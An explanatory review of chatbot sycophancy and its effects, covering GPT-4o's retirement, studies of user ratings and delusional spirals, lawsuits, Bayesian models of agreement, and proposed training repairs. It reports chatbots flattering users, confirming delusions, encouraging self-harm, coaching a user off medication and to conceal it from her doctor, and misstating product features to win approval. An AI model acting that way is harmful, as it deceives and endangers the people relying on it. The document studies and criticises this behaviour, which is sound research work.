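More than 20,000 people signed petitions over GPT-4o's retirement. Schechner (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, describes a user, Brandon Estrella, who cried at the news and credits the model with talking him out of a suicide attempt. If he is right, the warmth that made the model popular also helped him greatly, and a developer would also be wrong to treat all of that warmth as flattery. A researcher at Syracuse University found clear signs of emotional attachment in about 27% of posts from the campaign to keep the model.

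OpenAI says that feedback from the subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot sounds. Some of these subscribers may have preferred a warm style before they used ChatGPT, but others may have developed the preference over months of talking to GPT-4o. If so, GPT-4o helped form the preferences that OpenAI used to design its successors.

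## Records of everyday use and reports of harm

Companies that run chatbots have users' conversations as well as their ratings, and in these conversations users sometimes mention what they did with the advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, including Mrinank Sharma, who had led the 2023 study that looked in preference data for the cause of sycophancy.

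The team looked for what it calls disempowerment, in which a conversation leads someone to believe false things about reality, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each kind. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, letting a wrong statistic pass counted as mild, and confirming a delusion counted as severe. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a generous test on a four-level scale, so the rates are approximate.

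Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer. There were signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that the user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The last two figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software.

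In the conversations that could distort users' beliefs, Claude validated what the user already believed more often than it invented falsehoods, which was rare. In some severe cases, it wrote "CONFIRMED" when users claimed that a conspiracy was stalking them or that they were prophets, and the users then made larger claims. Across all these conversations, the most common subject was what someone else was thinking or feeling.

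These figures measure how often such conversations occur, but there is no comparison group of similar people who didn't use Claude. Someone who already believes in a conspiracy may bring the belief to any listener. The researchers also found that moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released new models. They don't attribute the rise to the models, because it was gradual and the people giving feedback may have changed too.

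### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. The pattern held within each subject area, so it isn't just because people rate relationship advice more generously than computer code. But the comparison is between different conversations, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker answer.

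The share of thumbs-ups was much lower than average in conversations with signs that users had followed the advice and acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own. In the December sample, some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, including one who wrote, "it wasn't me."

If a user's approval starts high and later falls, the chatbot may have caused a change in the user that wore off, such as anger at an ex-partner that cooled overnight. But a bad outcome can also lower the rating, even if the chatbot did not change the user.

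The way the researchers identified these cases also helps explain the low ratings. They often relied on expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. Users who sent a drafted message and were pleased with the result would not have counted. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to rate the same conversation twice, so the study doesn't show that any individual's approval fell.

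Conversations in which users had adopted a false belief received more thumbs-ups than average. The conversations could have earned these ratings by changing what users believed, if the new belief lasted, and most such users in the December sample expressed continued belief. But users who leaned towards the belief from the start might give the same rating. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that ratings from a single session miss both later regret and beliefs that become entrenched, and that companies rarely observe what happens after a conversation ends.

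Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model of the kind used to train Claude favors disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies, had Claude generate 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. Stronger selection barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. The reward model, which the company had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, therefore seems to rate disempowering ones less highly than users do, though it didn't discourage them either. The prompts were artificial and the automated grader was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect.

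### What users say about sycophancy

Users describe the change in themselves more directly on Reddit. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments on r/ChatGPT from the second half of 2025. They searched for 73 words related to sycophancy, then read the results for common themes.

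Many users recognized sycophancy by its stock phrases, such as praise for the question at the start of every answer. Others tested for it. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a startup proposed deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported them all. People also asked other chatbots the same question, or asked it again with a different slant to see whether the answer changed. Some users responded by writing instructions that demanded criticism, while others skipped the compliments, switched to another chatbot, or stopped discussing personal matters with chatbots.

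Some users valued the agreement, including people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation. Several compared ChatGPT's warmth to the unconditional acceptance that some therapists offer. One user, who said they worked in mental health, praised GPT-4o for telling people that asking for help had taken courage. This is not flattery if it is true of the person. Noshin and colleagues treat the boundary between support and sycophancy as dependent on context.

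The researchers estimated that about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophantic behavior and 9.5% negative ones. They got these figures by matching words to lists, including a standard dictionary of emotional words, and describe them as approximate. Users who never notice sycophancy can't report it, and those who post about it are unlikely to be typical.

One post comes close to a first-person description of induced change. ChatGPT's praise had convinced the user that a project would succeed. When they learned that it praised nearly everything, their confidence collapsed and they gave the project up. They wrote this after the disappointment, so their memory of it may be unreliable. Another user recalled GPT-4o's April release as objective and the versions after May as sycophantic. If they meant 2025, this is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's account.

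### Delusional spirals

A delusional spiral is a long series of conversations in which a user becomes confident of something outlandish. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, came to think he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy but carried on. By late 2025, a support organization called the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases, and journalists had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

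*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the full chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers listed 28 behaviors and used a language model to check each message for them. Its labels matched the majority human label 77.9% of the time.

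In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot attributed great significance to the user or their ideas, in one case suggesting that an insight could be worth billions. The paper also classifies most of the chatbot's messages as sycophantic, giving the share as more than 70% in one passage and more than 80% in another. But its definition of sycophancy includes restating what the user has just said, which accounted for 36.3% of messages. Good therapists also do this, so the 37.5% figure is a better measure of flattery.

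Conversations tended to last more than twice as long after a message in which either side expressed romantic interest. They also lasted longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or told users that their ideas were hugely important. If these messages cause people to keep talking, a developer that selects for long conversations, as Chai did, would encourage such messages. But people who are already absorbed in a conversation may both prompt these messages and stay longer, and the analysis can't separate the two explanations.

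The most serious failures involved people in crisis. In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

Nobody can estimate how common such conversations are from these logs, because they came from only 19 volunteers, many of them recruited through a support group. The researchers also excluded logs with no sign of delusion, so unsurprisingly every participant had delusional beliefs. Without logs from similar people who came to no harm, it isn't clear which of the chatbot's behaviors were unusual. The logs do show that a widely used chatbot could support a delusion over thousands of messages, and that one participant died by suicide while messaging with it.

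### Lawsuits over GPT-4o

In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. Moore and colleagues report that 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers the next month to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". More cases followed in 2026. In one, described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt. Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three further suits on October 16, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

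OpenAI has admitted that the April 2025 update was sycophantic, but it disputes responsibility for deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI denied the allegations and said that Raine's own misuse of the product had caused or contributed to the harm, to the extent anything could be called a cause.

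A suit filed on October 27, 2026 concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy who died in February. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents allege that GPT-4o made a plan for her to stop her seizure medication in about 25 days, told her not to mention this to her doctor and praised her for refusing a blood test. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said the model was no longer in use. When that article was published, the company had not answered the complaint in court, and the allegations were unproven. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) cites a Reuters report that eight states had filed separate suits over harm to users.

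The *New York Times* obtained Wan's conversations, and The Insider's *ChatGPT помог женщине с эпилепсией тайно от врача отказаться от лекарства* summarizes the newspaper's findings in Russian. Wan needed a new job by mid-February to stay in the United States and felt the drug slowed her speech and thinking, so at first the chatbot was supporting something she already wanted. But she told it at least 158 times that she was anxious about the withdrawal, and when she asked near the end whether to take the drug again, it told her to hold out. By then it was arguing against her doubts and for a plan it had helped write, so a tendency to agree with users doesn't fully explain what it did.

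A court could rule against OpenAI for not having better safeguards without deciding whether thumbs-up clicks had made GPT-4o flattering. The chat logs also don't show what the same model would have written if OpenAI had trained it without those clicks.

Comparing models on similar conversations can show whether the problem lies only with the users. The Insider describes an April study in which researchers in New York and London found that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini tended to support delusional ideas, while Claude and GPT-5.2 interrupted such conversations and advised people to get help. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test built from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, found that current chatbots still showed behavior typical of such spirals. The differences in the April study suggest that developers' choices matter, but models differ in too many ways for either study to isolate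 the effect of training on user approval.

### How agreement can strengthen a false belief

Several papers from 2026 use mathematics to ask whether agreement alone could produce a spiral, even in a user who reasons well. The simplest account is in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. A person forms a hypothesis from some initial evidence and tells it to a chatbot, which replies with examples chosen to fit. The person takes these for independent evidence. If d₀ is the initial evidence, d₁ is the chatbot's example and h is any hypothesis, then on average

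E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Across many people with the same initial evidence, the average belief in each hypothesis stays the same, but each person becomes more certain. Suppose 100 café owners see the same figures and each thinks their plan has a 60% chance of working. About 60 will tell the chatbot it will work and 40 that it won't. If they hold to those views and the chatbot keeps supplying matching examples, about 60 will end up nearly sure of success and 40 nearly sure of failure, although none has learned anything about the plan.

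The researchers tested this on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, that all three numbers were even. Many other rules also fit the sequence, such as "increases by two". After each guess, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave another sequence that obeyed the true rule.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
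|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had almost the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. People using a fifth version, told to make them feel intelligent and correct, did no worse than those using the ordinary one, and 11.8% of them found the rule. This suggests that the choice of examples misled people more than praise did, as in the political experiments described earlier. The researchers don't know why GPT-5.1 picked confirming examples. Training on approval could be the reason, but the model may also have treated a stated guess as a request to verify it.

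Chandra and colleagues model a longer conversation about a single yes-or-no question. The user starts out undecided and states an opinion in each round, drawn at random according to how strongly they believe each side. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. With probability π, it gives whatever reply will most increase the user's belief in the stated opinion, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully. The user assumes every reply is impartial and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

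In the main simulations, each piece of evidence has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, so a reply multiplies the odds of whichever answer it supports by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. A user who starts at even odds becomes 99% sure of the false answer once the replies supporting it outnumber those against it by 12. This almost never happened within 100 rounds with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the simulations with one that was always sycophantic. Even at π = 0.1, the rate was higher than with an impartial chatbot.

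Preventing the chatbot from lying reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Each piece of evidence has a 40% chance of favoring the false answer, so a chatbot choosing between two pieces will have at least one that does in 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6²). If the user already states the false belief every round, a truthful chatbot that is sycophantic in more than about 42% of rounds will supply more evidence for the belief than against it. Chandra and colleagues suggest that leading models are sycophantic roughly 50% to 70% of the time, but that figure comes from SycEval, the pressure test described earlier, and agreement there may not correspond closely to π, the sycophancy rate in their model.

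They also simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how often it was. Spirals became much rarer, but sycophancy still made them more common. Moderately sycophantic chatbots were the most dangerous for this user, since constant agreement was easy to detect. Truthful chatbots misled the informed user more often than lying ones did, probably because selective facts are harder to detect than lies.

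The model leaves out the friends, doctors and search engines a user could consult, and any pleasure the user might get from praise. The simulated user never rates a reply, and the researchers set the chatbot's sycophancy themselves. The simulations therefore show how agreement could change a belief, but not whether the changed belief would earn the chatbot more approval.

Later models add some of the missing parts. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) sets the strength of the chatbot's flattery separately from the strength of its repetition of the user's views, and finds that a user can settle into either of two stable beliefs, one of them delusional. It treats the chatbot as a linear function to keep the mathematics manageable. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) extends such models to users who also influence one another, because most people discuss their beliefs with others who may disagree.

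## Attempts to repair the feedback

In the models of delusional spirals, researchers set the chatbot's level of sycophancy directly. A developer can lower it only by changing how feedback shapes the chatbot. Filtering conversations and adding safety data helped only partly in the simulated training described earlier, because training still rewarded gaming. Other repairs change the feedback itself, and each one also tests the causal account. If a chatbot can gain approval in a way that doesn't depend on helping the user, blocking that way should make approval a better measure of how much it helps.

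### Rating after the outcome

A user who rates a chatbot's reply immediately is partly rating a prediction of how things will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards the chatbot for making that prediction more optimistic. They propose collecting the rating after the user has seen what happened.

Suppose a successful café is worth +10 to the owner and a failed one −10, and the plan has a 30% chance of success. Praise raises the owner's estimate to 90%, and the owner signs the lease. Just after the conversation, the decision seems worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. On average, it is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4. A frank reply persuades the owner to drop the plan, which is worth 0 both then and in hindsight. Immediate ratings would favor the praise by 8 points, and ratings in hindsight would favor the frank reply by 4.

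Letting people make real mistakes to collect ratings would be costly and unethical, so Liang and colleagues have a language model simulate the outcome. The simulator doesn't see the chatbot's reply, so persuasive writing can't improve the simulated outcome. The simulator can still be wrong, and if it overestimates how many cafés succeed, the chatbot may learn to recommend opening them.

The researchers trained small Llama models to advise simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and courses. The chatbot could see the prices and features of three options, but the customer had to ask about them. A choice that failed the customer's requirement scored −1, and choosing nothing scored 0. A suitable choice scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings in the shopping task, satisfaction rose but the average score fell below zero.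 In one case, it claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, though neither did. When it was trained on hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and scores rose.

Two hundred people each used one of two trained chatbots in a simulated shop. They rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, which gave the researchers a measure of regret.

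| Chatbot trained on | First rating (1–5) | Second rating (1–5) | Score of the decision | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings of the two chatbots were almost equal, so a live test based on them would have given little reason to choose the better one. Hindsight training also restored the link between approval and help. First ratings correlated with the quality of decisions among users of the hindsight-trained chatbot, but not significantly among users of the other.

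The experiment is good evidence about one kind of induced change, a false belief about a product, but it did not involve praise or self-image. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower is better, the model's score changed little, from 0.685 before training to 0.700 after training on immediate ratings or 0.667 after training on hindsight ratings.

Hindsight can also reduce the effect of a rater's lasting preference for agreement, if the outcome matters more to the rater than the praise did. It helps less with questions that later events may never settle, such as who was at fault in a quarrel. Anderson and colleagues suggest asking volunteers about real outcomes days or weeks later, first to evaluate models and eventually to train them. Their example is a user who repeatedly seeks reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting answer may be reasonable, but weeks of them can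 delay an honest assessment, and a late rating wouldn't show which answer to change.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the source of the covariance theorem, proposes a correction to the reward that leaves the ratings as they are. When a user has stated something false, a reply that agrees loses λ points:

corrected reward = r − λ × A

Here r is the original reward, and A is 1 if the reply agrees with the false claim and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement is

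λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀))

where β is the optimization pressure, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections.

In the earlier example, 30% of the starting model's replies agreed with a false belief, and agreement earned half a point more than correction, so the penalty is 0.5 at any β. It keeps the share of agreeing replies at 30%, whereas training without it at β = 4 would raise the share to 76%. In the example with one brilliant correction in a hundred, the penalty is 0.83 at β = 1 and 0.19 at β = 2. At β = 3 it is zero, because training already favors correction.

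The paper proves that this penalty keeps agreement from rising above the starting model's level while changing the result of training as little as possible. But it does not remove sycophancy the starting model has already learned from fine-tuning, as the small open models described earlier had. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper suggests a single value that prevents growth on average. The researchers did not train a model with the penalty. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when selecting among candidate replies.

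The penalty applies only to false claims, so in theory it has no effect when the user is right. But to apply it, a developer must be able to detect both agreement and false claims. Suppose a user makes a correct claim, 70% of the starting model's replies agree, and agreement earns 0.2 points more than disagreement. At β = 4, training would raise the share of agreeing replies to 84%. If the system wrongly classified the claim as false and subtracted 0.5 points for agreement, the share would instead fall to 41%.

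Some evidence suggests a detector could make this distinction. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes a study presented in October 2026 that found separate internal representations of flattery, sycophantic agreement and well-founded agreement in language models. The researchers could strengthen or weaken each without noticeably changing the others. A detector that works on ordinary replies may fail once training rewards the chatbot for evading it, especially when agreement is implicit in what a reply leaves out. Flattery would also need its own measure, because a reply can praise a café plan without endorsing any claim that a developer can label false.

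The penalty doesn't depend on why raters liked agreement, so it can offset either their existing taste for it or an induced change in the raters that has affected the reward model. A single penalty value suits an existing taste better, because the effect of an induced change varies more between raters.

### Removing the reward for changing the rater

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a repair that works directly on the causal graph. They call part of an agent's environment "delicate" (such as, perhaps, a person's political beliefs) if it is hard to say what condition it should be in and easy to harm it by deliberate action. They then calculate the agent's reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action.

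In the invented café figures, one path to approval runs through help (H) and another through how good the owner feels about themselves (F). If a developer treats F as delicate and uses ordinary advice as the default, the calculation holds F at 0.56 whatever the chatbot writes. The reward is then 0.2 + 0.4H + 0.4 × 0.56 = 0.424 + 0.4H, plus any bonus from a standing taste for praise.

| Reply | Help (H) | Probability of a thumbs-up | Path-specific reward |
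|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 0.6 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Praise that changes the rater | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.584 |
| Praise that suits a standing taste | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.808 |

With this repair, the chatbot no longer gains by making the owner feel better about themselves, so ordinary advice scores higher than praise that works by inducing that change. Praise that suits a taste the owner already has still scores higher than ordinary advice, because its bonus doesn't pass through F.

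Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, and an ordinary agent pushes them into a river to get past. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way, but if the person has already fallen in for some other reason, it takes the short path. Similarly, a chatbot with such an objective could adapt to a user's mood without having an incentive to create that mood.

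The researchers also tried the method in the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built. It slowed the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, but even random recommendations caused drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives remove the incentive to influence people but not the side effects of talking to them, so a chatbot that had learned effusive praise from its fine-tuning data might keep using it.

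To apply the method to a chatbot, a developer would have to estimate how each rater would have felt after a default reply, which is difficult because self-image is hard to observe. Experiments alone can't identify the effects over several steps, so the calculation needs a simulation or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues regard a frozen model of a person's preferences as a simple version of their method, because it holds those preferences fixed while the agent learns. By that reasoning, training with a frozen reward model already includes part of this repair, but it also preserves whatever the original raters liked.

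A harder problem is that good teaching also changes beliefs. A reply explaining that the café needs every customer to come back twice a week helps the owner by giving them a true belief. A developer who treats all beliefs as delicate would give the chatbot no credit for that, while one who treats only self-image as delicate would still reward it for convincing the owner that a bad plan was sound. Crediting only true beliefs would require the developer to specify which beliefs are desirable, which the method was meant to avoid. Mood raises the same difficulty, because comforting someone after a funeral helps by changing their mood. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as delicate is partly a moral question.

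### Letting someone else decide

Another approach is to rely less on the judgment of the person who received the reply and more on independent raters. Praise for the café plan should do little to flatter a rater who has no stake in it. But such a rater may still like agreeable writing in general, as the HH-RLHF crowdworkers seemed to, or be persuaded by a wrong answer. Independent raters therefore reduce the bias from existing tastes and from changes the reply causes in the rater, but don't eliminate it. They also know less about what the owner needs.

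After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised sycophancy tests that can block a launch. Such a test comes later, when a company chooses which model to release. It can catch sycophancy from either a standing taste or an induced change, because it is based on the replies, not on how much users enjoyed them. But it can miss a model that flatters only certain users, as standard tests did in the simulated training. And if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes, the test becomes another proxy.

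Anthropic included sycophancy in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block wider internal use of the model. OpenAI introduced the tests mainly because of the model's cyber abilities and capacity to act autonomously, but they show that a company can make a release depend on how a model behaves.

Developers can also replace some ratings with written rules and have a language model judge whether replies follow them. OpenAI's rules discourage sycophancy, and its Astra card adds that models should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* argues that its analysis supports this kind of feedback, since explicit rules need not inherit annotators' biases. Rules could address both standing taste and induced change, because they don't reward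 a reply for pleasing the user. But they depend on good wording, as the experiment with the supportiveness rubric showed.

### Sycophancy scores in 2026

Developers report that their newer models are less sycophantic. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) summarizes a system card in which Anthropic claims an improvement over earlier Claude models and other companies' leading models. According to an Anthropic post that PulseAugur reproduces, the company studied a million conversations, looked for where Claude became sycophantic, and used the findings to improve how it trained Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

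In June, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but had a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. A model could lower its sycophancy score by discouraging everyone, so a good test must also include users who deserve encouragement.

OpenAI has published results for a related problem, unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT. In the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the score for avoiding replies that encourage it rose from 0.507 in the August 2025 version to 0.976 in the October version. The company reports a further improvement in Astra on tests for users under 18. However, thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, saw no progress in that model on OpenAI's measures of mental health and emotional reliance. As thezvi pointed out, these measures check only whether replies break the company's policies, so undeserved praise for a café plan could easily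 pass.

Results on other tests are mixed. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. But Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100*, a table of results from April 2026, lists sycophancy rates of 34 for GPT-4o, 53 for GPT-5.2 and 68 for Gemini 3 Flash. The tests differ and the second used a small sample, but together they suggest that a newer model can do better on one kind of sycophancy and worse on another.

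БНТ Новини's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, a Bulgarian version of a German article from November 2026, describes a test by researchers in Würzburg. They wrote 192 questions in which people described their own manipulative, selfish or reckless behavior, justified it and asked whether they were right. In one question, a person had told their parents about their siblings' faults with money, hoping to gain the parents' trust. Alibaba's Qwen called this healthy and mature, while Claude pointed out warning signs. The chatbots challenged the behavior in nine cases out of ten. They agreed more often in gray areas, such as telling a partner white lies to avoid a conflict. The models were at least a year old, and each test was a single question and answer. The article adds that Google's newest Gemini model still missed the company's own target for balanced replies.

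Pressure over several turns can make a model apologize even when it doesn't change its factual claims. TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert* cites a report by UNESCO and University College London, which found that many models recalled climate facts well but quickly abandoned them when users objected. The reporter then challenged ChatGPT with false claims and an invented study, and it kept to the scientific consensus. After the reporter accused it of being unhelpful and threatened to leave, it apologized for being too defensive. A score that counted only changed facts would not have captured the apology.

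None of these results shows which repair worked. A new model usually differs from the last one in its data, rewards and size, and any of these could change how often it agrees with users. To isolate the effect of one repair, a developer would have to train the same model with and without it, as Liang and colleagues did with hindsight ratings. Most of the tests examine only what a model writes, so a lower sycophancy score doesn't show that users' approval has become a better measure of whether the model helped them.

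### The objection that this is paternalistic

All of these repairs give less weight to users' immediate ratings. The strongest objection is that adults are entitled to decide what kind of help they want. Someone who asks for encouragement before opening a café, for example, may know that most friends would be more critical. A company that discounts users' ratings puts its own values in place of theirs, and it may have commercial reasons to do so.

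Anderson and colleagues want companies to train models for long-term well-being, but they take the objection seriously. They would keep the ordinary mode and add an optional one. A user could ask the chatbot to act as a concierge to carry out requests, a collaborator to help think a problem through, or a coach to challenge them. When the chatbot disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or switch modes.

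They admit that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels also influence people's choices. It may also miss some of the people who need it most. An owner delighted with the praise has little reason to look for a coach, and the ordinary mode would still learn from the owner's thumbs-up.

Another counterargument is that training on clicks isn't neutral either. Anderson and colleagues point out that optimizing for engagement and retention already has long-term effects on people's lives that no one checks. A company that trains on immediate approval chooses to trust the user's judgment just after they read the reply, which may have changed that judgment. Asking the same user again later relies more on the user's own judgment, though it still favors their later judgment over their earlier one.

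The objection is therefore stronger when a rating reflects a lasting preference that the user understands and endorses. If the owner has always wanted encouragement, a company needs a good reason to withhold it. The objection is weaker when the user has asked for an accurate answer and the chatbot has misled them. Someone who chooses a warm tone for ChatGPT has not asked for false answers, such as that Nice is the capital of France.
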